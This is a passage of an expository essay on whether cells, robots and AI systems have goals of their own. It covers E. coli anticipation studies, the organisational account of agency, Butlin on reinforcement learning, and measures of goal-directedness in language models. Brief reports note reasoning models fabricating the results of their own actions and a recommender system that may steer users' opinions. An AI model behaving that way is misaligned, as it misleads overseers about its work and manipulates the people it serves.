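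Ginsburg and Jablonka would want more evidence before calling a paramecium conscious, because learning about one wire falls far short of unlimited associative learning.

### Preparing for what usually comes next

A cell can also prepare for an event without learning anything during its life. Lyon defines anticipation as the capacity to predict from an early stimulus what is likely to happen next. In microbes, natural selection may have linked the stimulus to the event that follows.

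*E. coli* becomes warmer when it enters a mammal's mouth, then encounters less oxygen in the gut. In 2008, Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie found that warming *E. coli* changed the activity of many genes in the same way as lowering its oxygen did. Warmth turned down genes that the cell needs to use oxygen, even when there was still plenty of oxygen.

The same genes might happen to help with both heat and low oxygen, which would explain this without anticipation. To test this, the researchers grew *E. coli* in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen instead of a fall. In fewer than 100 generations, the link between warmth and the genes for low oxygen had weakened considerably. The warmth itself had not changed, so this is good evidence that the response depends on what usually follows it.

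In 2009, Amir Mitchell, Yitzhak Pilpel and colleagues reported a similar case with two sugars. In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets lactose before maltose. Lactose partly switched on the genes for using maltose, but maltose did not switch on the genes for using lactose. A general response to sugar would not explain this difference. When the researchers grew the bacteria for 500 generations with lactose and no maltose, the effect of lactose on the maltose genes faded.

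Selectionists can explain these cases most directly, by saying that the early response is for dealing with maltose because it spread by helping earlier cells do so. On this view, a cell that meets lactose in the laboratory and never finds maltose has failed to achieve that purpose, although all its parts work. This explanation would face a serious problem if such a link persisted for thousands of generations after it had begun to reduce the cells' fitness, in a population with plenty of variation for selection to act on.

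On the organisational account, by contrast, the response has no function even in the first generation under the new conditions if making the maltose proteins no longer helps maintain the cell or its offspring. Supporters of both accounts would predict that the response will disappear if it reduces reproduction enough. They disagree about whether it had a function in the meantime, and no measurement of the bacteria would settle this.

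Sims would say that lactose makes the cell represent maltose, and he makes a similar claim about the yeasts that prepare for galactose. Dretske would disagree, as he would about representation in *E. coli*'s motors. The evidence can show where the connection between lactose and maltose came from, but not whether meaning has to come from an individual's own past.

### Changing what a cell needs

None of these studies isolates the effect of a cell's needs, because food usually changes both what a cell needs and what it senses. An experiment could separate these effects by changing what the cell needs without affecting its receptors. *E. coli* would suit this experiment because its receptor for aspartate also detects MeAsp, which cannot meet the cell's need for aspartate.

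Researchers could build a strain that makes its own aspartate only when they switch on a particular gene. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Grow all the cells with aspartate in the water, so that they start in the same condition.
2. Switch on the gene in half of them and remove the aspartate. The cells with the gene on make their own, while the others begin to run short.
3. After a short time, check that both groups have the same numbers of each receptor and swim at the same speed.
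4. Put both groups in a gradient of MeAsp and compare how strongly they climb it.
5. Repeat the test with ribose, which a different receptor detects and which does not supply aspartate.

The experimenters would also have to switch on the gene in ordinary cells, to check that this alone did not affect swimming. Adler's method could detect a fairly small difference with enough tubes. If his 15% error is the typical variation between tubes, then with 20 tubes per group a difference of 15% would be about three times its standard error.

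| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The cells short of aspartate climb more strongly towards MeAsp but not towards ribose | A specific need affects the pursuit of a chemical that resembles what the cell lacks |
| They climb more strongly towards both | A shortage makes the cell more responsive in general |
| There is no difference | A shortage of aspartate does not affect this behaviour in the short term |

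The standard account of the receptors predicts no difference, at least over a few minutes. Finding none would support Barandiaran and his colleagues in treating this kind of climbing as the work of a fixed subsystem, and they would have to deny that it is agency. If only the response to MeAsp changed, they could say that the cell was regulating its behaviour to meet its own need but was mistaken about where to find what it lacked. They would still have to reword their definition to allow for such mistakes.

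Selectionists could explain a specific effect by saying that the ancestors of *E. coli* often ran short of aspartate. A need that no ancestor had would be a harder test. In 2015, two research groups engineered *E. coli* that could not grow without a synthetic amino acid. If such cells began to gather around that amino acid because of what it did for their metabolism, past selection for finding it could not be the reason. Selectionists could still say that selection had favoured a general mechanism, such as Aer, for finding whatever helps the cell. Millikan's definition allows for this, so the result would be a problem only for a version of selectionism that ties each purpose to a particular chemical.

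Finding out whether a cell represents its goal would take a different experiment, like one psychologists have used with rats. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made some of them ill after eating the pellets. When the lever was available again but gave no pellets, these rats pressed it less than the others. Pressing the lever had never made them ill, so they seem to have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with illness.

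Researchers could try the same experiment with paramecia if the cells can learn to associate a vibration with a particular food. They would then pair the food with a mild poison, without any vibration, and later test the cells with the vibration alone. Control cells would get the same amount of poison at a different time from the food, in case the poison simply made them sluggish. If only the cells that had met the food and poison together stopped approaching in response to the vibration, this would be good evidence that the vibration had made them represent the food.

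That result would count strongly against DiFrisco and Gawne's belief that only some animals with complex nervous systems can represent an outcome. It would not count against the claim that goals require representation, because the paramecium would have represented an outcome. If the cells kept approaching, the vibration might merely trigger a learned movement. Defenders of the organisational account could still say that the food mattered to the cells. Korsgaard could deny this after either result, unless she had some reason to think the cells felt something.

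## Whether an artificial system could have goals of its own

Engineers could easily build a robot that searches more urgently for its charging station as its battery runs down. If hunger makes a cell swim harder for food, and this is a reason to think the food matters to the cell, then the robot's search might also be a reason to think electricity matters to the robot.

Defenders of the organisational account think this comparison is incomplete, because an investigator has to look at how a system is organised as well as how it responds. Di Paolo argues that a machine could emulate everything a hungry animal does without having anything at stake, and so without acting meaningfully. On his view, a system that cannot rebuild itself by its own activity only follows the rules of its design, however lifelike it looks.

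### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this reasoning to software. An algorithm is a sequence of precisely defined operations, such as a computer program carries out. His argument about goals goes roughly as follows:

1. An organism makes its own parts, and those parts channel the processes that make more parts.
2. Its first goal is to keep doing this, and nobody gave it that goal.
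3. An algorithm makes neither its own code nor the hardware it runs on. People supply both, along with the data and the target.
4. An algorithm's goals therefore always come from outside.

Jaeger accepts that an algorithm can choose between tasks without supervision, and that its programmers may specify a target only indirectly. For instance, he thinks a language model's target is to find patterns in a huge body of text so that it can complete phrases. He still concludes that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent".

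He also contrasts how cells and computers relate instructions to machinery. A cell's DNA codes for enzymes, including the ones that read and copy the DNA. These enzymes work only if they fold correctly, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell regulates. Computer designers instead keep programs as separate as possible from the machine, so that one machine can run any program. As a result, people can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works.

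The ability to be stopped and restarted is a weak way to distinguish a program from an organism, because biologists routinely freeze *E. coli* and revive it years later. But a thawed cell has to feed and repair itself again or it will die, while a reloaded program has nothing to repair.

A goal that comes from outside a system can still be the system's own, as the broiler chicken's hunger showed. Jaeger's argument therefore depends on the claim that algorithms do not maintain themselves.

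### The three conditions applied to machines

The 2009 definition of agency requires a system to be an individual, to be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and to generate the norm that this interaction serves. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies this definition to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

A language model takes in some text, calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one to the text, and repeats. Running the model after training changes nothing inside it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers build "agents" by giving a model stored summaries of earlier work, which act like those notes, along with prompts to plan and to check results, tools such as a web browser, and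 sometimes other models to work with.

The table gives their verdicts on language models, with one change explained below, and applies the same conditions to three other systems.

| System | Is it an individual? | Is it an active source of the interaction? | Does it generate its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It neither makes nor repairs its parts | Weakly. It changes the room, but each switch follows directly from the current reading | No. The householder sets the dial | No |
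| Robot that recharges itself | No. It renews its charge but not its battery, wheels or casing | Yes. It moves about and so changes what its sensors detect | No. Designers chose the charge at which it turns back, and an empty battery leaves it intact | No |
| Reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards | No. Its actions shape what it learns, but its program and stored settings last without any activity | Yes. Its outputs affect what it encounters next | No. Designers decide what earns a reward | No |
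| Language-model agent with memory and tools | No. People maintain the model, and it is unclear what belongs to the system | Largely, during a task, although someone else usually starts the task | No. Its targets come from training and instructions | No |

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the individual would be in a language model. It could be the text as it passes through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. Adding memory and tools makes the individual harder to identify, because the system's notes may be on one computer and the model on another, where it also serves thousands of other users.

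Drawing on the same 2009 definition, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) sets a looser test for agency. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and choose its outputs adaptively to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets these conditions depends on the frame of reference used to describe it. Someone who draws the boundary around a thermostat and treats 20 degrees as its goal can therefore call it an agent. Barandiaran and his colleagues wanted to avoid this dependence on the observer, so they required the system to produce its own boundary and norm, which a thermostat does not do.

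On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a language model is in no danger of falling apart if it performs badly. Engineers also choose the measure of error used in training. They add that a model does not detect its mistakes unless prompted to look for them. This evidence is less convincing now that newer "reasoning" models, which they also describe, have self-checking built in. But correcting errors does not by itself give a system its own norm, since a thermostat corrects errors too, but by a standard that somebody else chose.

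### What better performance would change

Barandiaran and Almendros revised their paper in 2025, when language models still scored far below people on tests of agents. They cite one such test, ARC-AGI-3, as easy for people and hard for machines. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out what counts as winning.

Barandiaran and Almendros thought that language models only partly met the condition of being an active source, and that memory and tools brought them closer to it. In long games like these, an agent's moves determine most of what it sees next, whether it plays well or badly, so "largely" now seems a fairer entry in the table than "partly".

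A language model that did well in games where it had to work out the goal would count against Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot handle problems nobody has defined for them. It would be much weaker evidence that algorithms can set their own goals, because the model would only be discovering what the games' designers had already decided counts as winning.

The other entries for language models stay the same because they depend on how a system is made and maintained, which a higher score doesn't change. Barandiaran and Almendros report that tools and other additions have raised models' scores significantly. This strengthens the doubt about individuality, because if so much depends on the software around the model, it is hard to say whether the player is the model alone or the model together with that software.

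If an agent did something that nobody asked for, that would count against the claim that algorithms always act on somebody's behalf, but it would not show that the agent had generated a norm. Training can produce a tendency that the engineers neither intended nor noticed, and the system may still have nothing to lose by following it.

### Norms without a metabolism

The 2009 definition does not limit agency to living things. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a philosopher who wants to write her paper well. They trace the standard she is trying to meet to a network of habits and interests that she maintains by acting on them. Her bodily survival does not depend on meeting it.

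An artificial system might have something like goals of its own. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) simulated a robot whose past behaviour shapes what it does next. Each combination of sensor readings and motor settings leaves a trace recording how that combination was changing. When the robot comes close to the same combination again, the trace pushes its motors to repeat what they did before. Traces fade unless the robot keeps returning to them, as a footpath fades unless people keep walking it. A pattern of behaviour therefore lasts only if it brings the robot back to situations where it will repeat the pattern.

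On this view, a habit can have its own conditions for survival. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* develops another habit-based controller and compares a habit's role in behaviour to a self-producing cell's role in biology. It defends this approach by arguing that imitating intelligent behaviour under norms imposed from outside cannot explain why a system would have norms of its own. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes habits as a source of norms that do not come from metabolism, because preserving habits guides much of what a person perceives, thinks and does.

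Some learning systems could have preferences that depend on being acted on. Suppose a program can choose between two games and never stops learning. If it forgets one game while practising the other, its preference for a game may last only as long as it keeps choosing that game. An engineer could test this by making it play the other game for a while and seeing whether the preference disappeared. If it did, the program would have been keeping the preference by acting on it, and nobody would have chosen which game it came to prefer.

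The memory of a language-model agent could also support such a pattern. When the agent replaces its old notes with a shorter summary, anything it leaves out is lost. A sentence that led the agent to copy it into every new summary would outlast the rest.

But chain letters also survive by getting people to copy them, and nobody thinks anything matters to a chain letter. To show that a habit sets a norm for a robot, defenders would have to find more than repetition. They could look for several habits that support one another in different ways, and for a process that strengthens a habit when it is in danger of fading. They would also have to explain why the habit's survival matters to the robot, as they already must for the smoker.

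### Robots that can fail and cells that people design

Other researchers have tried to give machines something more like a body to maintain. In the late 1940s, Ashby built the homeostat, a device with four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay within a certain range. When a needle went out of range, a switch kept changing that unit's connections until the needle settled. The machine could reach a stable arrangement that Ashby had not worked out in advance.

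In 2000, Di Paolo used a similar principle in simulated robots that drove towards lights. The robots' artificial nerve cells changed their connections whenever their activity left a set range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first went the wrong way, but after a long time some learned to approach the lights again.

These machines corrected faults without instructions for each one. But their builders had chosen the range each unit had to stay within, and a unit did not begin to fall apart when it left that range. By the organisational account's standard, the machines were adaptive in a loose sense but had no viability of their own to protect.

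In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with soft, sensor-filled bodies that could detect threats to their own condition and act on them. They hoped this vulnerability would lead to a machine equivalent of feeling. Damage could make a soft robot's situation worse without anyone changing a setting. But the same is true of a car, and a robot that avoids damage still doesn't make its own body.

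A robot that built replacements for all its parts, including the parts that did the building, would be much closer to a cell. If it also adjusted its behaviour to what it needed to keep existing, defenders of the organisational account could not deny that it had norms merely because it was made of metal. Jonas's argument concerns what an organism must do to continue existing and does not require the organism to be carbon-based.

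Synthetic biology shows more clearly that having a designer does not prevent a system from having goals of its own. In 2016, researchers at Craig Venter's institute reported a bacterium with a chemically synthesised genome of 473 genes, cut down from a natural one. The researchers chose which genes to keep, but the cell still has to feed itself to stay alive. On the organisational account, food is therefore as good for this cell as for any other. But they had to put the genome into an existing cell to get it working, and *A Matter of Time* observes that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

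Jaeger would not be surprised if such an attempt succeeded. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. His objection is to algorithms on digital computers, not to everything that people make.

### Butlin's argument from learning

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) classifies the reinforcement-learning agent differently because it uses a different view of agency. It sets aside the 2009 definition as too closely tied to biology and starts from Dretske, who held that a system acts for a reason when it has learned to use an internal state because of what that state indicates.

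Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it received the right label and adjusted its internal settings to make that label more likely. It learned to answer "panda" because some pattern of activity inside it correlated with pictures of pandas. This satisfies Dretske's conditions, but it is hard to say what goal AlexNet was pursuing.

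In reinforcement learning, by contrast, nobody gives the system the right answer. It produces an output, which affects the situation it faces next, and it receives a numerical reward. One method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, the system moves this estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

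R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action that looks best there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a system can turn left into a dead end for a reward of 2, or turn right for no reward into a corridor that leads to a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let the system correct half the error each time. After one trip to the right, its estimate for going down the corridor is 5, but its estimate for turning right is still zero. On a second trip, the error for turning right is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. Two trips to the left would have raised the estimate for turning left to only 1.5. The system now prefers to turn right because of where that leads, even though turning right has never earned an immediate reward.

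In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that a reinforcement-learning system as a whole has a goal, because its training selects actions for what they contribute over a series of exchanges with its surroundings. He calls such behaviour instrumental. Natural selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood, but this does not make the heart an agent. Butlin adds that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons.

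On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history, so it remains an agent if its engineers stop it from learning. A second system, trained only to copy the first one's choices from labelled examples, would not be an agent even if it behaved identically. Butlin accepts that Swampman, an accidental copy of a person, would also not be an agent at first. Butlin and Di Paolo agree that responses alone do not show whether a system has goals, but Di Paolo looks at its present organisation and Butlin at its past.

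In 2022, Butlin concluded that basic language models were not agents. During their first stage of training, they predict the next word of an existing text, so their predictions do not affect what they read next. Butlin noted that developers sometimes added reinforcement learning afterwards, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe how developers now use it to train reasoning models.

Whether training a language model with rewards is enough for agency depends on what counts as one output. If a complete answer is a single output and earns a single reward, the training resembles playing a row of slot machines, where a player learns which one pays best but her choice does not change what she faces next. Butlin denies that this kind of learning is enough for agency. If each word is an output, then each one changes the text from which the model continues. The case is clearer when a model learns by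 using tools over many steps. An early search determines which pages it reads later, so learning which searches eventually lead to reward would meet Butlin's conditions.

The entry under normativity still stands, because it concerns norms that come from self-maintenance, and Butlin offers a different source for a system's goals. The goal of earning reward can be the system's own even though engineers decided what to reward, just as animals' goals are their own even though natural selection settled much of what they find rewarding. Butlin gives a good reason to say that the goal belongs to the system and isn't just one that an observer ascribes to it. But a low score need not harm the system, so the argument leaves open whether success matters to it.

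### Two brains with the same score

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that we cannot tell from behaviour whether a goal means anything to the system that pursues it. Her animats are simulated creatures whose artificial brains have up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. Blocks fall towards the animat, which moves left or right to catch small ones and avoid large ones.

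She describes 50 separate populations that evolved for 60,000 generations, with selection favouring the animats that handled the most blocks correctly. Thirteen populations produced an animat with a perfect score. An observer could describe each of these animats as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones.

But their brains differed. In six of the thirteen, signals could travel back to elements that had helped produce them, while in the others, signals went only from sensors towards motors. Albantakis compares one brain of each kind using integrated information theory, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. The measure, Φ, is roughly the information lost when the system is divided at its weakest point. A brain with one-way connections has a Φ of zero because some part of it is unaffected by the rest. In the other brain, two elements between the sensors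 and motors affect each other, so together they have a Φ above zero.

Albantakis concludes that only the second brain contains a unified thing with borders of its own, while the first is a chain of switches that an observer chooses to group together. She argues that for a goal to mean something to a system, the system must first exist as a unified thing, and the goal must correspond to causal relations inside it.

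Albantakis's theory supports Di Paolo's advice to look inside the system, but she looks for something different. The two linked elements do not make or repair themselves, so they would fail his test. They also played no part in choosing the task, which she set. She argues that a system must be integrated to have a meaningful goal, but her argument does not show that a system with two linked elements has one.

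Evolution did not favour integration in this simple task, since about half of the successful brains were not integrated. Animats evolved more integrated brains in a harder task, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of sizes 4 and 5. Albantakis thinks integrated systems have an advantage when the world is complicated and resources are limited, although a one-way system with enough parts and time could in principle do any task.

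Critics could accept these findings but reject the theory she uses to interpret them. The experiments show that systems with different wiring can succeed equally well, but not that Φ is the right measure of whether a system has a point of view.

### Whether a simulated metabolism is a metabolism

Albantakis's standard is that information must exist physically before it can make a difference. Her animats were calculations on a computer, so applying that standard to them would mean looking at how the computer's circuits affect one another, as well as at a diagram of the simulated brain.

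The same problem arises for Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell. With A at 3 and the food level held at 1.0, the equation makes A fall towards zero, and the cell dies. But in the computer, a stored number has only become smaller. The computer keeps running, and a programmer can set A back to 3.

The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But some simulations are examples of what they simulate. Simulated addition is addition, and a game of chess on a screen is a game of chess. We therefore have to ask whether a simulated metabolism would be a real metabolism, as with chess, or only a model of one, as with the storm.

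If metabolism is only a pattern in which each process depends on others, then a program that reproduces the pattern has a metabolism, just as a program that plays chess is really playing chess. Jaeger accepts that programs can reproduce the circular pattern of autopoiesis to some extent. Some programs change their own rules as they run, and in 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed a closed loop of this kind in a form that a computer can process. Jaeger cites mathematical arguments that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Even if these arguments are correct, they don't rule out a program with needs, because a simple cell could have needs without doing everything that a natural cell does.

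Barandiaran's 2025 account requires a cell to do physical work to build its own constraints, so reproducing the cell's pattern is not enough. On this account, simulating metabolism does not produce it, just as simulating a storm does not produce wind or rain. The simulated cell represents the work, but its simulated chemistry does not power the computer or repair the memory chips.

Someone who believes in simulated life could reply that living cells don't maintain the laws of chemistry either. The program's rules would be the simulated cell's laws of nature, and under those rules the cell really has to feed or die. The stored numbers are also physical states of the computer, and they affect one another.

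This is a good reply to anyone who says that nothing real happens in a simulation. But a living cell makes the enzymes and membranes that carry out its chemistry, while the simulated cell makes none of the circuits that carry out its calculations. Anyone who agrees with Jonas that norms come from the work of staying in existence can therefore deny that the simulated cell has any norms. Someone who thinks the pattern is enough for norms can't use this difference to exclude the simulated cell, but will find it harder to exclude the glider, whose survival a computer's rules also determine.

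A program can compete for a computer's resources without being at risk of decay. In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for processing time and memory. A separate routine deleted programs when memory ran short. Without that routine, a program that did nothing could have stayed in memory, so the danger came from Ray's rules.

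A future program might have to earn the money for its electricity and hardware, and lose both if it failed, so its survival would depend on what it did in the real world. But a shop also has to earn money to stay open, and when it closes, the loss matters to its owners and workers rather than to the shop itself. To be in a position much like a cell's, the program would also have to regulate and renew the structures it depended on.

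### Separate measures of agency

A single yes or no can hide how close a machine comes. *A Matter of Time* instead distinguishes four conditions:

- Autonomy is the renewal, from within, of the constraints that make up a system, while matter and energy pass through it.
- Goal-directedness is self-maintenance that tends to keep the system viable.
- Agency requires the system to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
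- Open-endedness is the ability to rebuild what the system can sense and do, and even the norms that define its future viability.

These senses are narrower than the usual ones. A torpedo is not goal-directed in this sense, because reaching its target does not keep it viable. Having a preferred state is not enough either. *A Matter of Time* warns that if it were, a thermostat, a flame and a cell would all count as agents, although the norms that govern them have different origins.

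The theory compares systems by the relations among their processes. Two systems can each have relations that the other lacks, so the four conditions do not form a single scale of agency. For example, a program that plans many moves ahead anticipates far more than *E. coli* does but renews none of its hardware, whereas a primitive synthetic cell might renew itself while anticipating almost nothing.

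Giving a language model a longer memory or better foresight may improve its anticipation, but it does not make it more autonomous. An engineer could test a machine for autonomy by stopping outside maintenance and seeing whether it replaced its worn-out parts, including the parts that made the replacements. *A Matter of Time* is meant to cover artificial systems too, and it does not treat having a purpose from within as enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

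## Attributing goals to machines that have nothing at stake

A chess program has nothing at stake in a game, since the computer goes on running as before when the program is checkmated. Dennett pointed out that its opponent still does well to assume that it is trying to win. This is compatible with the organisational account. Jaeger and Barandiaran deny that the program has goals of its own or that winning matters to it, but they can agree that the assumption helps predict its moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

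People who have to deal with machines attribute goals to them, whatever philosophers conclude. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed a motive to a group of AI agents after examining their behaviour and reasoning. Such attributions can be well or badly supported, and researchers have tried to specify what would support them.

### Changing what an action does

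*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

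Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it sets off to the left, the probability is only 0.30. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice, say over many trials, will then set off to the left, and this change of policy makes it an agent.

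A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter makes the cheese's arrival independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it was interested in its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The same reasoning can reveal influence that nobody intended. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommendation system should aim for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from data about past users. If people's opinions had responded differently to the content, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the system would have made different recommendations. By their test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

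A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training stops. Butlin, by contrast, thinks a trained system remains an agent after it stops learning.

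*E. coli* is rather like the thermostat, since a cell keeps climbing a gradient of MeAsp even though this brings it no food. A population of cells does better. When warmth began to come before a rise in oxygen, the population's usual response to warmth weakened over generations. Language models are harder to classify. Even if engineers have frozen a model's settings, a user can tell it that "left" now means "right". If the model then gives the opposite command, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do, so it seems to pass the test.

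### Measuring how much a goal helps

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes or a no, and it requires the investigator to label some variables as the mechanisms by which the others work. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that one can describe the same mouse with or without such labels, and that the test finds an agent only in the description that has them. (MacDermott had worked on the earlier paper too.) Building on Dennett's intentional stance, they propose a measure with degrees, which works as follows:

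1. Choose a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For every level of success the system could have, work out the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Find which of these predictions fits the system's actual behaviour best.
4. Compare it with a goal-free baseline that treats all the available actions as equally likely.

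For a single choice among n actions, the score is the average of ln p − ln(1/n), where p is the probability of the action the system took under the best goal-based prediction. The score for a series of choices is the sum of the scores for each choice.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The baseline gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so its average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. A prediction that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an average of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50. The goal therefore improves the prediction by 0.19. Other predictions based on the same goal do worse:

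| Predicted chance of going towards the cheese | Improvement on the baseline |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | −0.24 |

The mouse's score of 0.19 is the highest of these. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that chose at random would score zero. A system that chose correctly 56% of the time, the figure calculated earlier for *E. coli*'s signal in a shallow gradient, would score about 0.007. Nearly 100 such choices would provide as much evidence of a goal as one choice by the perfect mouse.

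A reliable thermostat would get the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for keeping a room at 20 degrees, although it fails the test in *Discovering Agents*. Someone who ascribed that goal to the thermostat could predict its behavior perfectly in its usual surroundings, but be badly wrong once somebody installed a cooler. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure describes only the conditions in which the system has been observed, and that a goal that predicts well there may fail elsewhere.

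A high score is also more impressive for some goals than for others. In one experiment, a simulated traveller had to cross a grid of 40 squares without falling off a cliff. When one square counted as the goal, the best possible traveller scored 37.8. When four squares counted, it scored 18.9, because many more ways of moving would have succeeded. Anything that behaves predictably gets a perfect score if we define its goal as doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

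### Language models with a goal to pursue

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure only the second kind of failure. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

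In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but the typical error was 10% of a block's height, so a good estimate required repeated measurements. Suppose random pairs make towers of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill should let it reach 18 cm, and it reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the expected 3 cm gain. A less skilled model that could reach only 17 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

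The researchers gave eight models four tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. They also tested each model separately on the parts of each task, such as estimating the height of one block, to find out what it could do. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the start of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

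The models ranked fairly similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something general about them. But developers also train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing one of those aims instead of the one in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues say that they tested only the goal in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions, and newer models have since replaced all eight that they tested.

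*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence by asking agents to keep working until a separate program had confirmed a set number of valid, distinct items. Agents often stopped early or submitted the same item twice. In some settings, agents completed no tasks under standard control software, but software that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. Much of the persistence therefore came from the software around the model, which makes it harder to attribute the goal to the model itself.

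Persistence can also go too far. In one test in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models could abandon a goal when a better one was available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and just once in each. By the criteria philosophers took from Nagel, it showed a lot of persistence but little plasticity.

The most detailed of these studies, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, on mazes drawn as text, and also examined the model's internals. The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key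 and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that this comes from training text in which keys are associated with progress in games.

They then trained a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurred but usually placed the goal near its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct if the reconstructed map had been accurate. This is some evidence that the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match the map by chance.

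Someone who thinks goals require representation will want to know whether the model uses this map. Albantakis warns that an investigator may decode information from a brain that the brain never uses. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at certain points in the text. The experiment also does not test whether the model can represent an absent goal, because the goal square was in the text the model was given.

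*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because studies of behaviour depend on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are, and studies of internal states depend on how the investigator interprets them. The choice of what to measure does depend on the investigator, but once she has decided to ask about cheese, the mouse's score of 0.19 depends on the mouse. Her choice could make the result uninteresting, but it couldn't make a mouse that moves at random seek cheese.

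### Two reasons to stay in existence

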